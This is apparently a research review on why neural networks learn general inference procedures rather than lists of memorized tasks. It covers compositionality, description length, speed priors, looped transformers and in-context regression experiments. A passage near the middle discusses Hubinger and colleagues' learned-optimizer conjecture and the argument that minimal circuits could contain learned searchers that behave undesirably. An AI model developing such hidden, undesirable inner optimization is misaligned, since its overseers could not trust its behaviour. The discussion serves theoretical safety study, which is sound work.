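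Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. They treat f as independent of N, reasoning that a general optimization algorithm looks much the same in every environment, and they note that limited computing power caps x. They concede that N is vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. The assumption that matters most here is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. If instances share parts, tuning one part improves every instance that uses it, and the effective N is closer to the number of parts than to the number of instances.

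### Few parts and a rule for combining them

In terms of description length, a hypothesis space is *compositional* to the extent that a few parts and a short rule for combining them can describe it. Suppose there are 20 primitive operations that take 100 bits each, and each hypothesis is a sequence of five of them, with repeats allowed. If all the sequences differ in their effects, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million hypotheses. Writing them out separately, at 500 bits each, takes 1.6 billion bits. Describing the primitives takes 2,000 bits, and the rule "apply any five in order" might take another 500.

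The hypothesis space doesn't have to be large for the compositional description to be shorter than a list of written-out hypotheses. Given the primitives and the rule, naming a hypothesis takes about 22 bits, because each of its five positions has 20 options. The list is therefore longer once it contains six or more hypotheses.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, turn this idea into a number. They consider a set of representations Z, such as the internal activations of a network, and describe each one by a "sentence" of discrete symbols. The compositionality of Z is

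C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W),

where K(Z) is the length of the shortest description of Z and K(Z | W) is the length that remains when the sentences W are given. What remains is the function that turns sentences into representations, plus corrections for its errors. The sentences must be the ones that compress Z best, so nobody has to specify the parts in advance. As with Kolmogorov complexity itself, nobody can compute the exact value in general.

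For 1,000 hypotheses drawn from the 20-primitive space, the sentences take about 21,600 bits and the function takes 2,500, so the score is about 9.6. For 1,000 unrelated hypotheses of 500 bits each, the function is a lookup table that contains nearly all the information, and the score is barely above 1. The score also depends on sample size. Ten thousand hypotheses from the 20-primitive space would score about 87, because the sentences would take ten times as many bits in total and the function would stay the same size.

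*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition from the same group, based on merging collections. It measures how many extra bits it takes to describe the best model of the whole, given the best models of its parts. The paper uses a library of computer code as an example. A block of code that occurs once in each of two programs is not worth turning into a function in either program alone, but it may be when the two are compressed together. If the programs have nothing in common, the best joint library is the two old ones side by side, and the measure is about zero.

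A training set that covers many families of hypotheses can be large without being compositional. If coin problems and regression problems had nothing in common, the shortest description would contain a separate formula for each and no general inference engine.

### What exceptions cost

Each exception to the rule needs its own entry. In the 20-primitive space, an entry takes about 22 bits to identify the combination and up to 500 to specify what it does instead. Five such entries are longer than the primitives and the rule together. If 1 per cent of the combinations are exceptions, their entries take about 17 million bits. That is only about a hundredth of 1.6 billion, but special cases now make up almost the entire description. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree, with pure memorization as the limit at which description length grows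 with the dataset rather than with the complexity of its regularities.

Storing the exceptions may not shorten the total description. Suppose that ignoring an exception adds 10 bits each time it comes up. Storing it takes 522 bits, so the entry shortens the total once the exception has appeared 53 times. If training sequences are spread evenly over all 3.2 million combinations, that takes about 170 million sequences. Until then, the shortest total comes from applying the rule to the exceptions too and getting them wrong. A preference for short descriptions can therefore produce a general procedure with no exceptions, even for a world that has some.

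Context-sensitivity reduces the gain more systematically. If the effect of a primitive depends on the one before it, the description needs 400 entries for pairs, or 40,000 bits. If it depends on the previous two, the description needs 8,000 entries, or 800,000 bits. In a synthetic version of this comparison, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) built representations from a lookup table of word chunks, and the compositionality score fell as the chunks grew from single words to longer strings. Idioms such as "kicked the bucket" have the same effect in natural language, because their meaning does not follow from their words.

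### When the posterior does not split into parts

Even when hypotheses consist of parts, a network can't in general keep only a separate belief about each part, because data can make the parts dependent. Suppose two switches are independently on with probability 0.5 each, and a lamp lights when exactly one of them is on. Once someone sees that the lamp is lit, each switch still has a 0.5 chance of being on, but now one is on only if the other is off. Two separate beliefs of 0.5 would give a probability of 0.25 to both switches being on, which the lit lamp rules out.

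In the 20-primitive space, separate beliefs about the five positions take 95 numbers, while a full posterior over all the combinations can take 3,199,999. The five choices are independent under the prior, but the data make them dependent because many different combinations can explain the same observations.

Compositional structure in the hypothesis space still guarantees a short posterior map, because the upper bound on the map's description length still holds. But the short program behind that bound has to go through all 3.2 million hypotheses unless the problem permits a shortcut, so it may be slow.

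### Learning all combinations from a few

A network can benefit from compositional structure only if it can learn the parts from the tasks it sees. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many tasks this takes. In the paper's setting, a task has T steps, each performing one of D operations, so there are D^T tasks. The learner sees the output of every step.

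Suppose each task is a sequence of T operations, each chosen from the same D possibilities. About D ln(100DT) randomly chosen training tasks are provably enough for a learner to identify all the operations in a new task with probability of at least 98 per cent, given enough examples of that task. For D = 20 and T = 5, that is 185 training tasks out of 3.2 million possible tasks. This number comes mainly from the requirement that each of the 20 operations appear at least once in each of the five positions during training. The probability that n random tasks miss a particular operation in a particular position is (1 − 1/20)ⁿ, so with 185 tasks the probability that any of the 100 pairs is missing is below 1 per cent. The number of examples the learner needs from the new task grows only logarithmically with T and the number of training tasks.

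The theorem assumes a finite set of candidate operations that can be distinguished by their outputs, and an unlimited number of examples from each training task. It proves only that a successful learner exists, not that gradient-based training finds it.

Abedsoltan and colleagues therefore tested transformers on *parity* tasks. Each task has a hidden set of positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1. If the training examples give only final answers, the lamp problem arises, because each answer depends on all the hidden positions jointly. If the examples also give the running parity after each hidden position, every step provides evidence about one position, and the posterior splits into parts. With strings of 15 bits and seven hidden positions, training on about 122 tasks with these intermediate steps was enough for more than 95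 per cent accuracy on roughly 6,400 unseen tasks. In a smaller version with ten bits and two hidden positions, transformers trained without the steps stayed only slightly above chance on unseen tasks, however many tasks they trained on.

The choice of training tasks mattered too. In one test, with ten bits and three hidden positions, the researchers removed every training task that contained both bit 4 and bit 6. The network was still 96.2 per cent accurate on the missing tasks. They then removed every task that had bit 5 as its second hidden position, and accuracy on those tasks was 45.6 per cent, which is about chance, even though the training tasks still included bit 5 in the first and third positions. The network seems to have learned a separate part for each bit in each position, up to 30 in all. Ten parts and a rule that treats all positions alike would have been enough and would have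 a shorter description, so in this case training did not find the shortest map.

Two other theorems state the coverage condition more generally. According to *Learning by Analogy* (2025), a model can handle a new combination if every module in it has already received the inputs it needs in some training example. A model can handle a peacock eating rice if it has learned the relevant module from a chicken eating rice. The condition is easier to meet when each part interacts with few others. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) adds a requirement about the points where modules meet. Two modules that a model has learned well may fail to combine if training never included a value compatible with both. In the paper's experiments, which withheld certain skills from training and then tried to restore them, examples of a skill on its own were not enough for deep combinations. The models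 also needed examples that combined it with other skills.

Success on unseen combinations can also be misleading. Two different sequences of operations may compute the same function, so the model may in effect have already been trained on a supposedly new task. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that many positive results in this field may be artifacts of benchmark design.

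Where these theorems apply, they cover only new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned 20 primitives and the rule for combining them can cover 3.2 million hypotheses. A twenty-first primitive would add another 100 bits to the description, and those bits would have to come from further training or the context.

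## Running time and network depth, which a length count ignores

The upper bound on the posterior map's length comes from a program that scores every hypothesis in turn. This program is short because it contains little beyond the definition of the problem. A faster method usually needs extra instructions, though some formulas, such as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), are both short and fast. Where no such formula exists, the shortest program tends to be plain enumeration, however long it runs.

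### What enumeration costs

With 20 primitive operations, there are 3.2 million sequences of five. A computer that scores a billion hypotheses a second scores them all in about three milliseconds. Allowing sequences of ten only changes a 5 to a 10 in the program, but there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, of them, so each posterior takes nearly three hours. Posteriors for a million datasets would take more than 300 years.

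If the data include the output of every step, a program can treat each of the ten positions separately, which takes 200 scores instead of 10¹³. This shortcut doesn't work if the data include only the final output.

If the operations are noise-free and each has an inverse, a program can still shorten the search by working from both ends. It runs all 3.2 million five-step beginnings forwards from the inputs and all 3.2 million five-step endings backwards from the outputs, then looks for pairs whose intermediate results match. That is 6.4 million half-sequences instead of 10¹³ whole ones. The program is longer than enumeration because it needs code for the inverses and the matching, and it must store millions of intermediate results, but it is more than a million times faster.

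### Why no fast method works for every problem

A *Bayesian network* is a description of a probability distribution over many variables, not a type of neural network. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of a few other variables, called its parents. The size of the problem is the total size of these tables. Inference means calculating the probability of some variables given the observed values of others.

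Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, which means that a method with running time polynomial in the size of the network would also solve a very large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is because a Bayesian network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose there are 100 switches, each on with probability 0.5, and a lamp that lights only if the switches meet a long list of conditions such as "switch 3 is on or switch 17 is off". The network is small, but the lamp's probability of lighting is above zero only if some setting of the switches meets every condition, and finding out whether such a setting exists is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

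Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a posterior probability is NP-hard, whether the permitted error is absolute or relative. According to a textbook chapter, *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, this holds for any absolute error below 0.5, so even a very crude estimate can be infeasible. Random sampling doesn't help in the worst case either, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The switches and lamp are easy to simulate many times, but if the lamp lights in only one run out of 2¹⁰⁰, simulation will practically never produce a run that matches the observation "the lamp is lit".

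These are worst-case results, so inference can still be fast on particular problems. According to the textbook chapter, methods such as variable elimination can exploit conditional independence and work well when the variables are not highly interconnected. Dagum and Luby themselves found a fast randomized approximation in 1997 for networks without extreme probabilities. It requires that the probability of each value of a variable not change by too large a factor when the variable's parents change. Huggins concludes that determinism is the main source of difficulty. On that view, inference about the lamp is hard because the switches fully determine its state, and a noisier lamp would be easier.

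The theorems also concern a general engine, one that accepts *any* Bayesian network. They don't imply that inference is slow for one fixed prior and likelihood, although it can be, for example if the dataset can specify arbitrary conditions on the switches. If the usual conjectures are right, no general engine can be fast and accurate on every hypothesis space it can be given, and a trained network that answers quickly must be less than fully general or inaccurate on some problems.

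### Adding running time to description length

Levin proposed a measure of complexity that charges for time as well as length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, give the definition as

Kt(x) = min over p of { |p| + log t(p, x) },

where |p| is the length of program p in bits and t(p, x) is the time it takes to output x. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the running time costs one bit. For a posterior map, one can charge for the time that the program takes per dataset.

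Suppose the data include the output of every step in the ten-step problem, and enumeration takes 3,000 bits. A program that treats each position separately takes 3,030, so enumeration ranks first on length. Now add the log of each program's running time, counting one unit of time per score. This adds log₂(10¹³) ≈ 43 bits for enumeration and log₂(200) ≈ 8 for the other program. The totals are 3,043 and 3,038, so the program that treats each position separately now ranks first.

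The reversal depends on the shortcut having a short description. If describing it took 300 extra bits instead of 30, Levin's measure would rank enumeration first for every sequence length up to 71 steps, when enumeration must score about 10⁹² combinations. By the same measure, meeting in the middle saves only about 21 bits, fewer than three characters of code. A logarithmic penalty on running time is therefore very light. Levin's weighting is one of many. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) describes a continuum of measures that give different weights to length and the logarithm of running time.

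Levin's measure has the advantage of being computable. Given a program with a total of k bits, no program that runs for more than 2^k steps can have a lower total, so an exhaustive search is guaranteed to finish. That search would be too slow to be practical, but no such search is possible for Kolmogorov complexity, even in principle.

Penalising hypotheses for their running time doesn't make the inference procedure itself fast. Filan and colleagues study a prior that weights each program p by 2^(−|p|)/t, where t is its running time, so that slow programs count for less. If the data come from a source whose probabilities are quick to estimate, a predictor based on this prior does almost as well as one that knows the source. But nobody can compute the prior in polynomial time, and their method for computing it takes doubly exponential time. The prior has a short definition and favours fast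 programs, but its posterior map is very slow to compute.

A fixed time limit restricts programs much more than a logarithmic penalty on running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) minimises the total length of a two-part code, but only over programs that finish within the limit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue that the best program may then be longer than the process that generated the data. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An observer with unlimited time can simulate them, but one with limited time does better to learn which moving objects appear and how they interact. They also cite AlphaZero, which learned board games from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm have short descriptions, but the trained networks are large.

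A short prior and likelihood may not give a short posterior map when running time is limited. The bound on the map's length relies on the program that computes the map having unlimited time. Under a time limit, that program may be too slow, and the shortest one that is fast enough may be a long collection of precomputed results.

### A loop needs new weights in every layer

Enumeration is short because a computer can run the same few instructions 10¹³ times. In a *feedforward* network, data pass through each layer once, so each layer's weights contribute one step of the calculation. A 50-step procedure with 200,000 weights per step therefore takes 10 million weights, whereas it would take 200,000 if every step could use the same weights.

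At 16 bits per weight, the unrolled version takes 160 million bits and the looped version takes 3.2 million. A list of hypotheses at 64 bits each is longer than the looped version once it has more than 50,000 hypotheses, but it needs more than 2.5 million to be longer than the unrolled version. The unrolled version's length doesn't depend on the number of datasets, as the counting argument requires, as long as 50 steps are always enough, but it doubles if harder datasets need 100 steps.

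A finished network of 50 identical layers can be described briefly as one layer and an instruction to repeat it. But gradient descent adjusts each layer's weights separately and cannot copy an improvement from one layer to the next, so it would have to find the same step 50 times.

Transformers are a partial exception because each layer applies the same weights at every position in the sequence. But it does so in parallel, and no position's output goes back into the same layer, so the number of layers still limits the number of successive steps in one pass. A language model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each new token joins the context and the whole network runs again with the same weights. With 50 layers, 200 tokens of reasoning permit 10,000 successive steps without extra weights, although only the chosen tokens carry results from the last layer back to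 the first.

*Recurrent* networks build the loop into the architecture, and a *looped transformer* does the same with transformer layers. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) defines a looped transformer as a small stack of layers that runs L times, with each run taking the previous run's output as input. The number of shared weights does not depend on L. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes a compromise in which every loop uses the same large matrix plus its own small correction. If the 200,000 weights form a 400-by-500 matrix, corrections of rank 4 for 50 loops add 50 × 4 × (400 + 500) = 180,000 weights. The total of 380,000 is far closer to the looped version's count than to the unrolled version's.

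The premise that an algorithm's length is fixed holds for looped and recurrent networks and for models that write out their reasoning, but not for a plain stack of layers, where the length grows with the number of steps.

### The compute-budget objection

Some critics think the compression argument fails for ordinary deep learning because search loses its advantage there. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed number of layers, multiplications and memory slots for intermediate results, so it doesn't choose among programs with different running times. Human programmers like search because it is quick to write, but this doesn't help a network that already has millions of weights. Any computation the network uses to evaluate candidates is also unavailable for anything else. The critics therefore expect the network to learn a bundle of heuristics, meaning many special-purpose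 shortcuts that each work in some cases.

A network with 50 layers and 100 million multiplications per layer performs 5 billion multiplications per pass, which is too few to enumerate all the ten-step sequences. Scoring a hypothesis takes far more than one multiplication, but even at one each, the network could score only about one in 2,000 of the sequences.

Defenders of the argument reply that a search doesn't have to try out complete candidates. A person planning a trip to the shops first finds a free hour and then chooses a shop, rather than listing every possible trip. Solving an easier version of a problem, with most of the constraints dropped, guides the search in the full one. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls leaves the straight-line distance to the exit, which still helps in choosing which way to go. This way of making heuristics works for many different problems, so a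 network that used it could be both general and reasonably fast. Others expect networks to fall between pure search and no search, learning many heuristics along with a short search that uses them.

A further reply is that a system that constantly meets problems unlike any in its training can't rely on stored shortcuts, so training on varied problems favours general methods directly, apart from any preference for short descriptions. The critics grant something like this for domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. They also accept that search is recursive, since the same procedure can solve the smaller problems that make up a large one. But they think this favours search mainly in recurrent networks, which can reuse the procedure's weights.

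The two sides also disagree about whether gradient descent tends to find procedures with short descriptions. Defenders argue that a procedure that needs fewer weights leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights compute it and training is more likely to find one of them. Critics answer that weight decay pushes training toward small weights, and a network with small weights need not have a short description. The discussion did not resolve this.

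For posterior maps, the objection is strong against enumeration and much weaker against a family formula. Ridge regression requires solving a system of linear equations, which standard elimination does directly, without evaluating any candidates. The critics themselves say it would be strange to call such a method search. The objection is also weak against a short hypothesis list, since a single layer can score nine coin biases in parallel. It matters most for a general engine, which can't rely on a convenient formula for every hypothesis space.

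### Time penalties and minimal circuits

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They hypothesise that penalising description length favours learned optimizers, while penalising running time disfavours them, because finding useful heuristics once during training saves the network from repeating the search on every input. They add that most machine learning systems use far more computation in training than in any single run, which also favours heuristics. Their exceptions are chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs searched at run time. They also expect the ability to store and recall intermediate results to favour learned optimizers, since it gives a network more time to finish a calculation.

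This led them to what they call a speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer. A *Boolean circuit* is a loop-free arrangement of simple logic gates. Each gate runs once per input, so the number of gates measures both description length and computation. A circuit that scores 10¹³ hypotheses needs at least 10¹³ gates. If a stored answer takes about 100 gates, a table of answers is smaller than this circuit for up to about 100 billion datasets. If only program length counts, a program that enumerates the hypotheses becomes shorter than the table after a few dozen datasets.

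The conjecture covers only optimizers, so a circuit that applies Bayes' rule to a short list could be minimal even if the conjecture is true.

The post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that penalising circuit size would not reliably prevent learned search. For tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data", the fastest method may well be to train a model on the data and then run it. If so, the smallest circuit for a large set of such tasks must contain a learning algorithm, and that algorithm may produce a model that behaves undesirably on some task. The post accepts that a lookup table would probably be the smallest circuit when there are few problems, but expects a circuit that learns to be smaller once there are enough of them, by the same counting argument applied to gates instead of bits.

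A commenter asks why the smallest circuit would search for a good policy when it could have that policy built in. With several tasks, it could first identify the task and then run the right policy. The author replies that some sets of tasks are too large for this. One example is finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function, where something like gradient descent is hard to beat. The commenter agrees that a table would do worse there, but still expects good heuristics to beat general learning. The proof doesn't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that there are tasks whose smallest circuit searches for a policy. It shows that the circuit's bad behaviour on one of those tasks would carry over to a single combined task.

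For posterior maps, the reply seems right where one formula covers the whole family. No table can hold a separate answer for each of 10¹⁰⁶ regression summaries, and the linear algebra needs a modest number of gates. Where the only known procedure is enumeration, the commenter's heuristics are the more likely outcome.

### Looped transformers and learned algorithms

If repeating weights shortens the description of an algorithm, looped networks should learn such algorithms more readily. The clearest theoretical case is linear regression. According to the review *Context Collapse* (2026), Gatmiry and colleagues proved in 2024 that the best looped transformer for this task performs one step of *preconditioned gradient descent* per loop. Each step multiplies the direction that reduces the error by a fixed matrix, then moves the estimate of the hidden vector in the resulting direction. The network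 stores the weights for this step once and reuses them in every loop.

The fixed matrix is close to the inverse covariance of the training inputs, so the rule is partly specific to those inputs. The theorem also describes the optimum of a simplified model. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) treats it as an open question whether trained looped transformers perform similar updates. It suggests testing this by comparing their predictions with gradient descent loop by loop and by changing the covariance of the inputs.

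Experiments on reasoning fit the description-length account fairly well. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares a stack of k layers that runs L times with an ordinary stack of kL layers, which has the same depth but L times as many weights. On simple reasoning tasks, the looped model does about as well as the larger one and much better than k layers that run once. In language modelling, it memorizes less well than the larger model and makes worse predictions overall, but it reasons nearly as well. Weight sharing therefore seems to reduce a model's capacity to store facts more than its ability to carry out a procedure.

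*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. The network receives a sequence of permutations, like shuffles of a few cards, and must give the combined result after each one. The researchers built networks with an effective depth of 12 layers and varied how many different sets of weights the layers used, adjusting the width to keep the total number of weights the same. They then tested the networks on sequences of 64 shuffles, longer than those in training.

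| Task | One shared set of weights | Two sets | Twelve sets (no sharing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 shuffles of four cards | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 60 shuffles of five cards | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

On the five-card task, networks with three or more sets of weights failed to learn. But two sets did better than one on both tasks, every accuracy is low, and each figure averages only three runs. When the researchers instead kept the width constant, the network without sharing had about ten times as many weights as the fully shared one and did slightly better. Sharing helped when weights were scarce, as a count of description length would suggest, but having more weights made up for not sharing them.

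Zhang and colleagues also found that training can fail to reach a short solution even when one exists. Only 8 of 22 training runs from scratch learned to chain the 60 five-card shuffles. With all 120 shuffles of five cards, the standard curriculum always failed. When the network first learned to combine two shuffles and only then moved on to longer sequences, all ten runs succeeded. This curriculum made the solution easier to find without making it shorter.

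The learned procedure worked through the sequence from left to right, at close to the minimum speed needed to finish within the number of loops used in training. The looped networks did not learn to combine the shuffles in a tree, which in theory would take far fewer loops. Extra loops could also reduce accuracy. On sequences of 32 four-card shuffles, one group of models had an accuracy of 0.69 with 8 loops, 0.97 with 16 and 0.78 with 48. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) likewise describes earlier results on extra loops as mixed.

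A looped network can perform different steps on different loops, even though it reuses the same weights. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow eight links in a graph and report where they end up. In one model, some loops advanced by one link and others by two. The researchers then froze the weights and trained a small linear layer to alter the internal state just before an extra loop. One such layer made the loop advance by one link in 99.6 per cent of cases, and another made it advance by two in 98.2 per cent. The incoming state therefore determined which of at least two operations the same weights performed. Control deteriorated with repetition, and by the eighth extra loop a mixture of one-link and two-link steps gave the right answer only 10 per cent of the time.

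Larger looped language models are harder to classify. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines whether such a model is one program that runs repeatedly or a deeper transformer that reuses its weights. The shared layers have the same average effect every time when measured from one loop to the next, which fits the first description. But a layer's effect on the final output depends on when it runs, and layers with the same weights are no more alike in this effect than other pairs of layers, which fits the second.

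## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

Counting bits can establish when a formula is shorter than a list of hypotheses, but finding out which one a trained network learns takes an experiment. Researchers usually fix M tasks before training. Each training sequence comes from one of those tasks, with fresh inputs and noise, so sequences almost never repeat. After training, researchers test the network on new sequences from the M tasks and on sequences from tasks it wasn't trained on.

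The list and the formula give different answers on new tasks. Suppose the only training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, and the test data come from a line with slope 1.8. As examples accumulate, the hypothesis list puts nearly all its weight on slope 1, the closer of its two entries, while the ridge regression formula converges to 1.8. The list does better on the training tasks because there are only two slopes to distinguish.

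### Transformed images

An early version of this experiment used image classification. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task had its own random linear transformation of the pixels and random reassignment of the ten labels. A transformer read labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

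The transformer's behaviour changed twice as the number of training tasks, M, grew. With few tasks, it memorized them all and gained nothing from the labelled examples. With more tasks, it improved as it saw more examples, but only on tasks from its training set. It used the examples to identify which known task it faced, as inference over a list of hypotheses does. It could learn new transformations from examples only when trained on at least 2¹³ = 8,192 tasks.

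Kirsch and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers that saw one image at a time, with no labelled examples to learn from. As the counting argument predicts, the number of tasks these classifiers could handle rose in proportion to their size, while a large enough transformer could handle a seemingly unlimited number once it had trained on enough of them.

To see how general the learned procedure was, the researchers gave the MNIST-trained transformer 99 labelled examples from other datasets and tested it on the hundredth. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

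| Dataset | Transformer | Gradient descent on the same examples |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 74% | 70% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62% | 51% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53% | 38% |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 19% | 15% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15% | 10% |

The procedure generalized well to images of clothing and Japanese characters, but barely to photographs and house numbers. Gradient descent also did poorly on the last two, so the low scores partly reflect how hard it is to learn about photographs from 99 raw examples. When the researchers preprocessed the images with a network already trained on photographs, accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45 per cent.

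More tasks did not always help. With many tasks and small batches, some networks neither memorized nor generalized within 50,000 training steps, because they were stuck on a loss plateau. Using one fixed label assignment for part of each batch removed the plateau. The networks then memorized that easy part first and learned the general procedure afterwards. The general solution was also available to the stuck networks, but training hadn't reached it.

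### Linear regression in eight dimensions

Raventós and colleagues chose a linear regression problem in which both competing solutions have exact formulas. Each task has a hidden vector of eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network, an 8-layer transformer, reads up to 16 examples with noise of variance σ² = 0.25 and predicts each output from the examples before it. It trained for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million in total.

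Both methods estimate the hidden vector and multiply the estimate by the new input. The hypothesis list averages the M stored vectors with weights proportional to exp(−S/2σ²) and is the best predictor on the training tasks. Ridge regression estimates the vector as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy and is the best predictor for tasks drawn from the whole normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the list. It was excellent on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the list on new tasks but somewhat worse on the training tasks, which were the only ones that counted towards its loss.

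This change looks gradual when plotted against M. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues looked at the effect of more training data. With 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the network's predictions less like those of ridge regression, but with 2¹⁵ or more tasks, it made them more like those of ridge regression. The effect was the same whether the extra data came from larger batches or longer training. A smaller transformer had a threshold near 2^11.5 tasks, which did not change with eight times as much data.

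Under the two-part code, more training on the same tasks should eventually favour the list, but above the threshold the networks moved away from it throughout training.

The researchers also tested the network on tasks between pairs of training vectors, moving in steps from one vector to the other while keeping the length at the average of the two. With 2⁵ training tasks, the network's error at the halfway point matched the list's and was well above ridge regression's. With 2¹⁰ tasks, its error there fell between the two, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression's.

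A model that remembered its training tasks imprecisely might also do well on new tasks that fall between them. To check this, the researchers replaced each stored vector with a narrow Gaussian distribution and tuned the width for the best performance on new tasks. From 2¹³ training tasks on, the transformer beat even this version, so it was doing something better than remembering its tasks imprecisely.

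The threshold was about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions, 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32, so it rose roughly in proportion to the dimension. (These runs used a larger network, twice as many examples as dimensions, and noise scaled to keep the problem equally hard.) By contrast, the number of entries a list needs to imitate ridge regression grows exponentially with the dimension, from about 2²² in 8 dimensions to 2⁸⁸ in 32 by the soft-covering estimate. With 2²⁰ training tasks, the transformer's predictions stayed close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the list's predictions moved further from it as the dimension rose. The transformer's success on new tasks therefore can't come from a list that happens to cover the space.

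Further evidence comes from comparing the weights of small transformers trained on M tasks with those of transformers that received a new task for every sequence. When M was about 2¹³ or more, averaging the weights of one network of each kind gave a network with almost the same training loss as either original. With fewer tasks, the averaged network was much worse than either. Networks trained on many tasks thus seem to reach the same region of weight space as networks trained without a finite set of tasks.

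### Does the list fit into the network?

A lack of room in the network does not obviously explain the threshold. At 2¹⁴ tasks, the list contains 16,384 × 8 = 131,072 numbers, and the network has about 1.6 million weights, twelve times as many. At 8 bits per number, the list takes two thirds of a bit per weight, though the network also needs some weights to process the examples and compare them with the list.

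Changes in network size give mixed evidence. The small transformer has an eighth as many weights as the standard one and a threshold about an eighth as high, as expected if storage were the limit. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the standard network did not.

The results for higher dimensions are harder to explain by a storage limit. The larger network in those runs has about 9.4 million weights, whatever the dimension of the problem. Doubling the dimension doubled the threshold, so the list at the threshold grew from 131,072 numbers in 8 dimensions to about 2.1 million in 32. If the network had a fixed amount of room for stored vectors, the threshold should have halved, because each vector would take up twice as much room.

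Using a list of tasks may be harder than storing it. To weigh 16,384 tasks, the network has to compare each one with the examples. A standard transformer of this size has 512 hidden units in each of its eight layers, or 4,096 in all, which is too few for every task to have its own. Tasks can share units, so this limit isn't strict, but it is tighter than the number of weights suggests.

The two-part code would also put the switch at a very different point. A sequence of 16 examples gives about 22 bits of information about the hidden vector, so a list of 2¹⁴ tasks saves roughly 22 − 14 = 8 bits per sequence compared with ridge regression. At 64 bits per task, the list takes about a million bits. An ideal learner would therefore prefer the list after about 130,000 sequences, a thousandth of the training run. The estimate is rough, especially because the network trained on squared error rather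 than code length, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Either training penalises the list far more heavily than the two-part code does, or training has trouble finding the list. Wurgaft and colleagues' complexity-based model allows for both, since it fits the strength of the simplicity bias and the speed of learning to the trained networks.

Raventós and colleagues increased *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero during training, over three orders of magnitude, and the threshold fell consistently. The networks also became worse at imitating ridge regression on new tasks. The lower threshold fits the idea that some pressure towards simplicity favours the formula, although small weights are not the same as a short description.

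### One threshold of speed and one of capacity

A network may learn the general procedure instead of the list because the list takes too long to learn. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied a simpler problem in which a transformer sees 100 items with their labels and must then give the label of one of them. It can copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. The network recalled labels and never learned to copy when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 item-label pairs, and it copied when the set had far more. Near that threshold, runs with different random starting weights ended up at one solution or the other, rarely in between.

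In this account, one part of the network memorizes, another part copies, and the output is the sum of the two. Once the memorizing part predicts a label well, little error remains for the copying part to learn from. If memorization finishes first, copying never develops. More pairs slow memorization, which gives copying time to form. The network may therefore not memorize all the pairs, even if it has ample capacity to do so.

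Work on Markov chains suggests that speed and capacity each set a separate threshold. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, so a table of transition probabilities describes the whole process. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) introduced an experiment in which a transformer trains on sequences from a fixed set of chains. A network that holds a hypothesis list recognises the chain and looks up its table. A network that holds the family formula counts how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence so far. When the training set contained few chains, the researchers could reconstruct the chains' transition tables from the network's weights, which is unusually direct evidence of a stored list.

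In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) repeated the experiment with ten states and a two-layer transformer, and traced the circuit behind each solution. The memorizing circuit condenses the sequence into an internal summary that identifies the chain, then converts this summary into predictions. When the researchers inserted the summary from one chain's sequence while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain's table.

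The first threshold is at about 94 chains. Below it, the network goes straight to memorizing, and above it, the counting circuit forms first. To test whether the speed at which each circuit develops sets this threshold, Gibson and colleagues changed those speeds. Slowing the counting circuit, without changing what the network could represent, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the memorizing circuit the identity of the chain that produced each sequence raised the threshold about tenfold. Limited capacity is an implausible explanation here, since 94 ten-state chains, with 90 free probabilities each, amount to only 8,460 numbers.

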